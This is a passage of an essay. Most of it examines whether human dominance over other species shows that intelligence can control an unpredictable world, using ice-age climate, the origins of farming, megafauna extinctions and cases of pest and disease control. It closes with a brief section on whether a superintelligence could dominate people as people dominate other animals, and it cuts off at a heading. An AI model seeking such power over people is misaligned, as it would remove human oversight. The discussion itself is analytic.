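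People reached Australia and the Arctic when the human population was far smaller than it is now, so a large population cannot explain that spread. Contact between small bands is a more plausible explanation. Population size can explain more of what happened after farming began, when food production and population could each increase the other.

This argument assumes that learners usually fall short of the people they copy. Henrich notes that for very simple skills, learners may typically do better than the people they copy, because they can work out improvements. In that case α is negative, and skill grows even if N is 1. He thinks this is rare for human crafts, because people find the easy improvements within a few generations. People may therefore need large populations partly because individual human reasoning is too weak to find the remaining improvements reliably.

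## Whether time and a steadier climate did the work

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming, cities and states appeared only in the last 4 percent of that time. They came after the last ice age gave way, about 11,700 years ago, to the Holocene, the warm and comparatively steady period that continues today. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024), in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, describe humans as "rather ordinary, even rare" for most of their existence. If people had large effects on the planet only once the climate had become steadier, it is misleading to say that they overcame uncertainty, because some of it went away on its own.

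### How unsteady the ice-age climate was

Greenland's ice preserves more than 100,000 years of snowfall in layers. The share of heavy oxygen atoms in a layer indicates roughly how warm Greenland was when the snow fell, and the dust reflects how dry distant deserts were. Cores from this ice show that the climate of the last ice age, which began about 115,000 years ago, switched repeatedly between very cold phases and milder ones, each lasting hundreds to thousands of years.

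Climate scientists call the sudden warmings Dansgaard–Oeschger events. *The anatomy of past abrupt warmings recorded in Greenland ice* (Capron, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2021) reports that Greenland warmed by 5 to 16 °C within a few decades to centuries, and that most of the transitions timed in the study took less than a hundred years. *Temperature reconstruction from 10 to 120 kyr b2k* puts the largest warming at 16.5 ± 3 °C. *High-Resolution Greenland Ice Core Data Show Abrupt Climate Change* reports that in the last two events, the source of the moisture that fell on Greenland shifted within one to three years, and the air then warmed over about 50 years.

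IPCC's *Abrupt Climatic Changes in the Glacial-Interglacial Record* describes the abrupt changes of the ice age as larger and more widespread than those of the Holocene. The worst Holocene disturbance was a cold, dry spell about 8,200 years ago. Alley (1997) found that most indicators in the Greenland ice moved further from normal during it than at any time since. NOAA's *Post Glacial Cooling 8,200 Years Ago* (2021) estimates that it lasted about 150 years.

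But Greenland exaggerates the contrast. Rehfeld, Münch and colleagues, in *Global patterns of declining temperature variability from Last Glacial Maximum to Holocene*, compared ice cores and sediments from around the world. They measured variance, which grows with the square of the temperature swings, so its square root shows how much larger a typical swing was in the ice age:

| Region | Ice-age variance compared with the Holocene | Size of a typical swing compared with the Holocene |
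|---|---|---|
| Greenland | 73 times | 8.5 times |
| Mid-latitudes | 5 to 11 times | 2.3 to 3.3 times |
| Tropics | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| World outside Greenland | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |

Nobody lived in Greenland during the ice age, so the other rows matter more for human history. However, Rehfeld and colleagues used the period from 27,000 to 19,000 years ago, which contains only one small Dansgaard–Oeschger event. These events were most pronounced between 59,000 and 27,000 years ago, according to *Volcanism-induced collapse and recovery of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. Sediments off California, which cover that whole period, indicate that the water temperature swung by about 8 °C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2 °C in the Holocene.

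### Why farming may have had to wait

In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) cite the Californian figures to support two claims. They argue that nobody could have developed farming in the last ice age, at the end of the Pleistocene epoch, and that in the Holocene, given enough time, farming was bound to take over wherever the land suited it.

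One reason for the first claim is that crops fail in extreme weather. Even now, weather destroys roughly 10 percent of a typical country's harvest. Richerson and colleagues suggest that floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade in the ice age. Suppose a village stores enough grain to survive one disastrous year but not two in a row. If each year has an independent 1 percent chance of disaster, it will take about 10,000 years on average for two disastrous years to come in a row, compared with only about 110 years if the chance is 10 percent.

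Foragers were less exposed because they did not depend on a few plants. When the best oaks failed, for example, the acorn gatherers of California collected from less favoured species. They could change their plans within days, while a farmer has to wait for the next season.

Farming also takes a long time to develop. People who replace much of their meat with plants need other sources of protein, such as beans, and ways to remove plant toxins. They also have to reorganise their year and divide work differently between men and women. Richerson and colleagues estimate that the shift from simple foraging to village farming took some 4,000 years in the Near East, one of the fastest cases. In the ice age, the climate would probably have changed before people could complete the shift.

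A third obstacle was low carbon dioxide, which had nothing to do with unpredictability. The air contained about 190 parts per million during the ice age, compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene. *Uncooling the planet* explains that this kept the wild ancestors of cereals near the lower limit of photosynthesis, so growing them offered little advantage over foraging. Richerson and colleagues say they cannot tell whether low carbon dioxide, drought or an unstable climate was the main obstacle.

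A cold period called the Younger Dryas, from about 12,900 to 11,600 years ago, helps to separate these causes. Just before it, the Natufian people of the eastern Mediterranean had settled in villages and were harvesting wild wheat and barley. When the cold returned, they went back to a mobile life although carbon dioxide was still rising, so low carbon dioxide can't explain the change. The climate became both colder and less stable, so the change doesn't show that instability was to blame.

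### Why farming may have been bound to spread

The second claim rests on competition. A group that gets more food from the same land can support more people, and in the long run tends to displace or absorb its neighbours. Richerson and colleagues call this a competitive ratchet.

They also reject the theory that farming began because the population had slowly grown until foraging could no longer feed it. Let π be the population as a share of what the land can support, π₀ its starting value and r the growth rate when food is plentiful. The standard equation for limited growth gives the time to reach π:

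t = (1/r) ln[π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))]

At a growth rate of 1 percent a year, a population takes only about 920 years to grow from 1 percent of the number its environment can support to 99 percent. At that rate, even 10,000 people would fill the whole Old World in about 1,400 years. People would therefore have faced population pressure many times during the ice age. On this account, the pace of change depended on how fast people improved their methods, and the climate limited how far those improvements could go.

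### Objections and newer evidence

The best evidence that the origins of farming had a common cause is their timing. Richerson and colleagues count about ten independent origins, seven of them well documented, and all seven fall in the Holocene, the last 11,600 years. If each had come at a random moment in the last 50,000 years, the chance of all seven falling in the Holocene would be about 1 in 28,000. Random timing is a somewhat unfair comparison, because people everywhere were accumulating knowledge and were more likely to start late than early. The origins are also thousands of years apart. Farming began in the Near East soon after the Holocene began, but in eastern North America only about 6,000 years ago.

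Rehfeld and colleagues question the contrast between a chaotic ice age and a very stable Holocene, and the conclusions others have drawn from it about how societies developed. Judging by their figures, a steadier climate explains the start of farming least well in the tropics, where people in several places began to farm although temperature swings had shrunk by less than a third. Carbon dioxide rose everywhere, so it looks like a better explanation there. But tropical crops depend heavily on rain, which they did not measure.

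An earlier warm period provides another test. Some records suggest that the climate was steady from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago, about as long as the Holocene has lasted, and carbon dioxide was plentiful. *Homo sapiens* already existed, but nobody farmed. Other records suggest that this period was much less steady than the Holocene. If the climate was steady, a good climate was not enough for farming to begin, and people also needed abilities or inherited knowledge they did not yet have. Richerson and colleagues think this very likely.

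Newer regional studies suggest that even the Holocene's milder disturbances could disrupt early farming. Borrell, Junno and Barceló (2015), in *Synchronous Environmental and Cultural Change in the Emergence of Agricultural Economies*, found a break in the archaeological record of the northern Levant about 10,000 years ago that coincided with a short period of climatic instability. By contrast, the first farming communities of central Europe established themselves between about 7,600 and 6,900 years ago, when rainfall was relatively stable, according to *Tree-ring stable isotopes from the European Alps reveal long-term summer drying*. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that climate was the cause, because climate records contain so many changes that some will coincide with cultural ones by chance.

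The claim that farming was bound to spread is harder to test. *Cultural transmission and ecological opportunity jointly shaped global patterns of reliance* examines 1,291 traditional societies and notes that some never farmed, some farmed only a little, and some went back to foraging. How much a society relied on farming depended partly on how well its surroundings had suited the first domesticated species. Foragers also held most of Australia and California until Europeans arrived. Richerson and colleagues can reply that these societies had not had enough time, but the same reply could be made about any society that did not farm. *Pathways to social inequality* describes the role of a stable climate in the origin of farming as still widely debated.

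Farming did not make humans dominant at once, either. According to Richerson, Boyd and Efferson, early farming populations in the Near East grew about as fast as foraging populations in western North America. The much faster growth that farming made possible is hard to detect before the middle of the Holocene.

### Instability as a source of intelligence

Other researchers argue that the unstable climate made humans clever. In 1996 the palaeoanthropologist Rick Potts proposed that early humans evolved to cope with changing surroundings in general rather than with any one habitat, such as the savannah, a process he called variability selection.

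The idea works only if conditions change often enough. A specialist might leave 1.10 offspring in a wet generation but 0.85 in a dry one, while a versatile type leaves 0.98 in either. Over one wet and one dry generation, the specialist's numbers are multiplied by 0.935 and the versatile type's by 0.960, so the versatile type takes over if the two keep alternating. But in 500 years of wet conditions, or 20 generations, the versatile type becomes ten times rarer relative to the specialist. In 2,500 years it becomes about 100,000 times rarer, and a small population would probably lose it before the next dry phase. Ice-age phases lasted anywhere from hundreds to thousands of years, so only some were short enough for this process.

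Potts's best evidence comes from Olorgesailie, in Kenya, where people made much the same large handaxes for about 700,000 years. By 320,000 years ago they had switched to smaller, more varied tools and were bringing in volcanic glass from many kilometres away. A sediment core from nearby, which Potts and colleagues described in 2020, indicates that water and vegetation became much more changeable from about 400,000 years ago. Erosion has removed the layers at Olorgesailie from between about 500,000 and 320,000 years ago, so nobody can tell whether the tools there changed before or after the surroundings did.

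In *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture*, Richerson and Boyd (1998) propose that climate fluctuations favoured learning, especially from other people. Such learning requires a large brain, which uses about 16 percent of a resting human's energy, compared with about 3 percent for an average mammal. Many of the ice-age fluctuations happened at an intermediate pace, which is when social learning is most useful in the earlier models of copying.

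Richerson, Boyd and Efferson add that rapid climate swings seem to have grown over the last 400,000 to 800,000 years, while brains and culture developed in a similar pattern. This is weak evidence, because any two things that increase over the same period will look related. Other mammals also lived through the swings, and many evolved larger brains, but none developed anything like human culture. So an unstable climate can't have been enough to produce human intelligence, though it may have been necessary.

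### Spreading before the climate settled

People reached both Australia and the Arctic Ocean when the Dansgaard–Oeschger events were most pronounced, so a steadier climate cannot explain how humans spread into so many habitats. Such a spread does not always require a modern mind either. Richerson and Boyd note that earlier members of the human genus had reached East Asia at least 2.1 million years ago, though they did not settle the Arctic.

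The climate swings may even have helped people. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson suggest that people had a decisive advantage when conditions kept shifting, because they could change their methods faster than other large predators could. The human population began to grow steadily about 50,000 years ago, and many large animals died out, first in Eurasia and Australia and later in the Americas. Some researchers credit this growth to a lucky mutation that made *Homo sapiens* more creative. But Neanderthal culture also seems to have developed faster at about that time, which fits a shared cause such as the climate better than a mutation in one species.

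Spreading to new places and building up large populations need separate explanations. A small band could move on or change its diet when conditions changed, but a town needs the same fields to produce enough food every year for centuries.

### Brains and unfamiliar habitats in birds

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, intelligence helps individuals cope with change. Researchers can test this in birds, which have no cumulative technology. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues examined more than 600 attempts to introduce birds to new regions. Species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, apparently because they were better at inventing new ways to feed.

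In 2017 Trevor Fristoe and colleagues found that populations of large-brained birds were more stable when conditions varied. But when they reconstructed the birds' evolution, they found that large brains had often evolved first and then helped species move into variable habitats. If the same is true of humans, variable surroundings may better explain where intelligence proved useful than why it evolved.

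Later work limits both results. Fristoe and Carlos Botero compared 2,062 bird species in 2019 and found two ways to survive in places with harsh, unpredictable winters. Some birds have large brains, while others have small brains but big bodies, eat plentiful food that is hard to digest, and breed fast enough to recover from disasters. David Redding and colleagues analysed 4,346 bird introductions the same year and found that success depended mainly on conditions at the place of release, such as how well the climate suited the birds. Intelligence probably helps animals cope with uncertainty, but it is only one way to do so, and a suitable climate can matter more.

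### How slowly tools changed

Perhaps people needed a very long time to become dominant. The oldest known stone tools are 3.3 million years old, and some designs, such as the handaxe, lasted for more than a million years with little change. Toolmakers who kept a design for that long were not solving problems the way an engineer does, even if they were clever.

In 2024, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault measured this pace by counting the distinct steps needed to make stone tools from 57 sites. The tools they used for comparison, made by other primates, by novices and by striking stones at random, took one to six steps.

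| Period | Steps in making a tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

Paige and Perreault infer that cumulative culture probably began around 600,000 years ago, well before *Homo sapiens* appeared, because toolmakers could have worked out most of the earlier methods alone. It could have begun earlier, since people may have accumulated knowledge about wood, hides or plants that left no trace. The number of steps in making a tool is also an imperfect measure of progress, because a simpler method can be an improvement.

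A long, slow start does not require any outside obstacle. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson describe models in which knowledge supports a larger population, more people produce more inventions, and each invention can be combined with the others. In a simple version, the growth of knowledge A depends on its own square:

dA/dt = kA²

Here k is a constant, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100,000 years, ten doublings take just under 200,000, and the last five take about 6,000. Someone living at the end would see almost no growth for most of that history, then very rapid growth, even though the rule never changed.

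The late explosion is therefore not evidence of a change in the climate. But the equation describes a single connected population, so it does not explain why people in Mexico, China and the Near East, who had no contact, all began to farm within several thousand years of one another after so long without it. The two explanations are compatible, since the climate may have determined when farming could begin and accumulated knowledge how quickly people took it up.

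### What people overcame and what they were spared

Experience became more valuable in the Holocene because average conditions stayed similar for long enough that seed, calendars and customs from one century still worked in the next. The weather was no less chaotic than before, and a farmer 8,000 years ago could not forecast next month's rain any better than a hunter could 40,000 years ago.

Heninger and Johnson warned that statistical prediction also fails when a chaotic system's long-run pattern shifts. The ice-age climate may be an example. Capron and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on what triggered the warmings, and that in some simulations they arise from interactions of air, ice and ocean without an external trigger. People survived these shifts and settled three more continents during them. This is evidence that intelligence and culture can cope with deep uncertainty,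 although human numbers stayed small and people built no cities.

Unpredictability may not have been what held people back during the ice age, since carbon dioxide was also low and they had less knowledge to build on. Still, the most impressive human achievements all come from a period when average climate conditions were unusually stable. No farming society has faced climate swings as large as those of the ice age, so nobody knows whether one could survive them.

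## How far human control of other species reaches

The argument from human dominance is meant to show that an agent can control its surroundings on a large scale without long forecasts. But much of the evidence for dominance concerns impact, which is any change to what happens to other species, intended or not. Control means getting the result one wanted, and it is durable if that result lasts. People who drain a marsh for farmland have an impact on its frogs even if nobody notices the frogs dying out. They have control if the land becomes dry enough to plough, and their control is durable if their grandchildren can still plough it.

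### What people and their animals weigh

In the 1850s, the world's wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that people and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half. An announcement from the Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon works, gives the wild total as 60 million tonnes. By those figures, people and their domesticated mammals outweigh wild mammals about 18 to 1. The 1850s figures rely on limited data, but the present gap is too large for errors of that kind to matter much.

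Milo (2025) compared movement by multiplying the weight of each kind of animal by the distance it travels. People on foot account for about six times as much movement as all wild birds, wild land mammals and land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined. Sea animals account for more than any other group, although fishing and whaling have halved their movement since 1850.

People have also taken over much of the land. Livestock production occupies more than a quarter of the Earth's land, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*. *Circling the drain* reports that people have altered 70 percent of the land where plants could grow, and that the total weight of land plants has fallen by about half since farming began.

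Comparisons with the more distant past are much less certain. Our World in Data estimates that the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by roughly 85 percent over 100,000 years, while the weight of all mammals has risen greatly. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that people often quote such figures without their uncertainty, although the estimates of early animal numbers depend on assumptions that one researcher considered reasonable. If there were more wild mammals in the early period than estimated, their decline was steeper and the rise in total mammal weight was smaller.

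Humans are far from dominant by biomass. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, points out that bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, more than a thousand times the roughly 0.06 billion tonnes in all living people. Land arthropods weigh about as much as people and livestock together.

Organisms can also have an enormous impact without a brain. Cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, added oxygen to the air more than two billion years ago and changed the conditions for nearly all later life. The size of the human impact is therefore weak evidence of what intelligence can do, unless intelligence helps explain how people had that impact.

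Livestock are better evidence of control, because breeders choose which animals mate and farmers decide how many to keep. The wild ancestor of cattle, the aurochs, is extinct, and cattle survive only because people keep them. But farmers don't control everything that lives on a farm. Bird flu spread through American dairy herds in 2024, and dense herds make such outbreaks more likely.

### The large animals that died out

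Most of the largest land animals disappeared within the last 50,000 years or so. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eater that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. Plants, sea life and small land animals lost very few species in the same period. The timing varied by region:

| Region | When most of the losses occurred | Severity |
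|---|---|---|
| Africa and southern Asia | Spread over a long period | Moderate |
| Northern Eurasia | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago, varying by place | Severe |
| Australia and New Guinea | 60,000 to 40,000 years ago | Nearly total |
| North and South America | From 20,000–15,000 to 7,000–5,000 years ago | Very severe |
| Madagascar | About 1,000 years ago | Nearly total |
| New Zealand | About 600 years ago | Nearly total |

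Svenning and colleagues attribute the extinctions mainly to people. Every well-dated extinction in regions where no earlier human relative had lived came around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Earlier ice ages had similar climate swings without similar losses. Relatives of the elephant had lived in North America for 16 million years before they died out. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (2014) by comparing losses country by country. Svenning worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent.

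The evidence from North America is more divided. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, roughly estimated human and large-animal populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. Between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, animal numbers fell as the climate cooled but were not correlated with human numbers. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, had used the same collection of dates and linked three extinctions to hunting and five to climate. Stewart and colleagues think the earlier method did not separate uncertainty about dates from real changes in numbers.

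Their result is a problem for the theory that a fast-growing population of hunters quickly killed everything, but less of a problem for slow overhunting, which could continue even if the number of hunters stayed the same. Svenning and colleagues also cite spores of dung fungi, which became scarce in parts of North America 14,000 to 13,000 years ago. The animals were therefore probably already in decline before the cold of the Younger Dryas.

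In Australia, the direct evidence of hunting has become weaker. *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny* reports that nearly 90 percent of land species over 44 kg were gone by about 46,000 years ago, some time after people arrived. The best physical evidence that people butchered any of them was a cut in the shinbone of an extinct kangaroo. Archer, Akerman and colleagues (2025), in *Australia's First Peoples*, scanned the bone and found that someone had cut it after it dried and cracked. They suggest that this person was collecting fossils. Archer had helped make the original butchery claim, which makes the reversal more credible. This finding doesn't show that people were harmless, because very few sites of that age survive.

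Two papers from 2026, *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* and *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, still treat the dispute over what caused the extinctions as open. People were probably the main cause worldwide, because the extinctions happened at times too different to fit any one climate event. The case is strongest for islands such as New Zealand and weaker for any particular species on a continent.

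### Why animals unused to people may have suffered most

Large animals in Africa and southern Asia had lived alongside human relatives for a very long time, so they could have evolved ways to cope as hunters slowly improved. Animals in Australia, the Americas and remote islands had no such chance to adapt before skilled hunters arrived. Charles Darwin found the birds of the Galápagos so tame that he could push a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun.

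Svenning and colleagues say it is unclear how the African animals would have adapted. Another possibility is that the most vulnerable African species had died out long before. Human diseases were also more common where people had lived longest, which may have kept the number of hunters down.

Large animals were more vulnerable to hunting everywhere because they breed slowly. Suppose hunters kill slightly more of a herd each year than it can replace, so that it shrinks by 1 percent a year. Over 25 years they would see about a fifth fewer animals, which they could blame on bad luck or the weather. After 460 years, only one animal in a hundred would be left, even if nobody had wanted this or known it was happening.

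If people did cause most of these extinctions, then with stone tools and fire they had a large effect on other species long before writing or states. Svenning and colleagues describe a genetic study of 139 surviving species of large mammals, which found that more than 90 percent also declined steeply in prehistory, starting between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago. This is evidence that people affected other species, but not that they controlled them. Hunters who wipe out their best prey have less to eat, so the extinctions suggest that people could not manage the animals they depended on.

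### Two diseases that people eradicated

Smallpox is the clearest case of deliberate and lasting control. The World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Health workers searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each patient. A rash appeared within about two weeks of infection, so they soon knew where they had missed someone. The virus infected only humans, rarely spread from people without symptoms, and changed too slowly to escape the vaccine.

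Suppose each patient would infect five others if nobody were immune. If 75 percent of people are immune, each patient infects 1.25 others on average, and the outbreak grows. If 85 percent are immune, each patient infects 0.75 others on average, so a thousand cases fall to about three after 20 rounds of infection. The campaign did not have to predict where the next case would be, as long as workers found it quickly and kept the average below one.

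Rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle and their wild relatives, was a similar target. It made animals visibly ill within a week or two, and one vaccination protected them for life. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and international agencies declared the disease eradicated in 2011. Both successes are durable because neither virus exists outside laboratories. Most control of other species ends when people stop making corrections, but these two viruses will need none unless a stored virus escapes or someone recreates one.

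### The screwworm's return

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle and other warm-blooded animals. Because the female usually mates only once, people can suppress the fly by releasing males sterilised with radiation. A female that mates with one of these males lays eggs that don't hatch.

The method depends on numbers. Suppose that the fly multiplies fivefold each generation when every mating is fertile, and that sterile males compete for females as well as wild ones do. If there are N wild males and S sterile ones, a share N/(N + S) of matings is fertile, so the next generation has

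5N × N/(N + S)

wild males. The population shrinks only if S is more than four times N. Starting from a million wild males, two programmes would have very different results:

| Generation | Wild males with 9 million sterile males released each generation | Wild males with 3 million released each generation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 2 | 132,000 | 1,840,000 |
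| 3 | 9,500 | 3,490,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 9,390,000 |

The ratio of sterile to wild males rises every generation in the larger programme, so the same release works better each time, but it falls in the smaller one. A shortage of sterile flies can therefore turn success into failure quite suddenly.

The United States declared the screwworm fly eradicated in 1966. The country and its partners then pushed it south through Mexico and Central America (Gibbs, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, 2026). There were setbacks, including 95,000 U.S. cases in 1972 (The Daily Beast, *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*, 2026). But regular releases of sterile flies in Panama eventually kept the screwworm out of North America for years at a time.

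The barrier failed in early 2023. Reuters' *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (2026) reports that officials in Panama found about 800 screwworm cases that February and decided in April to raise production from 20 million sterile flies a week to 100 million. They took 19 months to reach that rate. By then the screwworm had reached Mexico, and it crossed into Texas in June 2026.

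By 29 November 2026, the United States had confirmed 191 screwworm infestations in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 104 of them that month, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). Reuters puts the supply of sterile flies at about 150 million a week, and Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) puts it at about 200 million. Experts recommend 500 million a week. A Texas plant due to open in April 2027 should eventually add 300 million. The US agriculture department is also testing a genetically modified strain that produces only males, which could double the useful output of each batch, according to Infobae's *Una plaga que Estados Unidos erradicó hace 60 años vuelve a instalarse* (2026).

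Officials had known about the problem since 2023 but lacked the capacity to respond, partly because changes of government and funding delays held up new plants. Low case counts also made the response look more successful than it was. The United States had only four new cases in August and three in September, but an entomologist told Marfa Public Radio that heat and drought had probably suppressed the fly. Cases surged in autumn, when the weather cooled and El Niño and two hurricanes brought rain. Nobody could have forecast those storms years ahead, but a larger reserve of sterile flies would have made forecasting them less important.

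### Sparrows, rabbits and bacteria

In 1958 the Chinese government told people to kill sparrows, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes, because sparrows ate grain. Crowds banged pots to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. The campaign succeeded at killing sparrows, but sparrows also eat insects, and insect damage to crops increased. In 1960 the government replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. Government policy was the main cause of the famine of those years, but the economist Eyal Frank and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the loss of the sparrows accounted for nearly two million deaths and almost 20 percent of the fall in crop production.

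Officials could count dead sparrows within days, but they had to wait at least a season to learn what had happened to the harvest. Some scientists had warned them about insects beforehand. The officials could control the sparrows, but this did not give them control over the grain harvest, which they wanted to increase.

Rabbits in Australia were able to resist efforts to control them. An English settler released about two dozen in 1859, and their descendants spread over most of the continent. Western Australia finished a fence more than 1,800 km long in 1907, but rabbits had already got past it. In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus, which at first killed more than 99 percent of the rabbits it infected, and the population collapsed.

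Within a few years, milder strains of the virus had taken over, because a rabbit that lives longer gives mosquitoes more time to spread the infection. The rabbits evolved too. The virologist Frank Fenner found that a strain that killed about 90 percent of rabbits with no history of the disease killed only about a quarter of those from a population that had been through seven epidemics. A second virus reduced rabbit numbers again after 1995, and rabbits have since evolved some resistance to it as well. There are still far fewer rabbits than in 1950, but people have had to keep finding new methods to control them.

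Bacteria adapt much faster than large animals. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and one in a hundred million resists a drug. The drug kills all but ten. If these double every hour and the immune system doesn't stop them, there will be a billion again in about 27 hours, all of them resistant. In the earlier example, the gene for wariness took 580 years to spread among large animals. Bacteria that double every hour go through the same number of generations in six days, and they can also pass resistance genes to one another.

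In 2024 an international project on antimicrobial resistance estimated that 1.14 million people died in 2021 who would have lived if their bacterial infections had responded to drugs. An estimated 4.71 million people, including those 1.14 million, would have lived if they had not had a resistant infection at all. The project forecasts that deaths caused by resistance will reach 1.91 million a year by 2050. Antibiotics still save a great many lives, and deaths from resistance among children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021. A doctor learns within days whether a drug has worked for a patient, but each prescription adds only slightly to resistance, and most of the harm falls on other people years later. Neither doctor nor patient therefore has much reason to correct the problem.

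### Whether the speed of feedback explains the results

If control works by correction, it should succeed when people see results quickly and the target adapts slowly. The cases compare as follows:

| Target | Time until people could see the result | How fast the target could adapt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | About two weeks | Very slowly | Eradicated |
| Rinderpest | One to two weeks | Very slowly | Eradicated |
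| Screwworm | Weeks | No clear adaptation so far | Cleared from North America, then returned |
| Sparrows in China | Days for birds, a season or more for crops | Hardly at all | Few sparrows, worse harvests |
| Rabbits in Australia | Weeks to months | Within a few years | Large fall, partial recovery |
| Bacteria | Days for a patient, years for a population | Days to years | Many cures, growing resistance |

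The pattern fits smallpox, rinderpest, rabbits and bacteria well. It also fits the global malaria campaign that began in 1955, which lost ground as mosquitoes evolved resistance to DDT. It doesn't explain the screwworm's return, which happened because people couldn't produce enough sterile flies. They saw the fly coming, and it didn't need to evolve. The sparrow campaign failed because people watched the wrong result. Measles is another exception. It causes an obvious rash and hasn't escaped its vaccine in over 60 years, but it spreads so easily that about 95 percent of people must be immune to stop it, and few countries have kept coverage that high.

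Fast feedback and a target that changes slowly make control possible, but people also have to measure what they care about and be able to act in time. A few well-known cases cannot prove this, because it's easy to find a pattern when the outcomes are already known.

### Power without foresight

Critics of the argument from human dominance can object that many of the largest human effects are accidents. Burning coal, for example, has helped warm the oceans and bleach coral, which nobody intended. On this view, human history shows that an intelligent species can be powerful without understanding the effects of its actions, which is hardly evidence that it can reach its goals in an unpredictable world.

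The objection is sound where the evidence shows only that people have affected other species. Deliberate control is better support for the argument, but people control only some species, such as cattle and the smallpox virus. The argument still holds in a weaker form, that where people could see and correct their mistakes, they have achieved a great deal of deliberate control without forecasting far ahead.

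Climate change is hard to control by correcting mistakes as they appear. The warming from each year's emissions builds up over decades, and much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so people can't quickly undo the damage once it is obvious. But Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, and by about 1980 scientists could predict roughly how much. People made less use of these forecasts than they could have, mostly for economic and political reasons.

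### Whether intelligence helps a species last

Klotz questions whether human dominance is a success if we judge a species by how long it survives. Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. When an asteroid wiped out about 76 percent of species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. Klotz finds no sign that intelligence helped. He also cites evidence that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction today, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

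Klotz's main argument is that general intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy that threatens the species using it. People took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. He thinks this threat is to be expected, because any ability to change the world deeply can also do harm that its users fail to predict.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because they are a whole group of species and *Homo sapiens* is just one. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so humans are young but not unusually short-lived. Mammals as a group have lasted more than 200 million years. Klotz also acknowledges that we are biased because we compare ourselves with the simple organisms that survived and forget the far greater number that died out.

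Other organisms can also endanger themselves. The oxygen that cyanobacteria released was poisonous to much of the life then on Earth, and some geologists think it helped cause an ice age in which ice covered most of the planet. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen they needed in winter. After one severe winter, only 42 were left. Humans may be the only organisms that can destroy themselves everywhere within a few years.

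That ability matters a great deal to how long human control can last, because even a small risk adds up over time. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, at one in six over the next century, as a personal judgement. He doesn't expect the risk to stay so high. If it did, humanity would have only a 16 percent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for the next thousand years, however well it controlled other species.

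Klotz thinks the strongest objection to his view is that intelligence may be able to prevent extinction. Horseshoe crabs cannot deflect an asteroid, but in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Klotz replies that people have so far created new dangers faster than ways to prevent them. He concludes only that the long-term value of general intelligence is still unknown, and 300,000 years of human existence is indeed too short a record to settle the question.

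## What the human case implies for advanced AI

Human control of other species is incomplete, but no other animal has come close to it. Some writers expect a superintelligence to have the same power over people that people have over chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a LessWrong post, points out that this comparison rests on a single case. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards but do not dominate them, and leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. Greater intelligence doesn't generally give an animal power over its neighbours, so humans probably crossed some threshold. Whether AI could cross another one depends largely on whether humans crossed theirs through better individual reasoning or through cumulative culture, which a single very intelligent machine might lack.

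### The case that intelligence alone gains little

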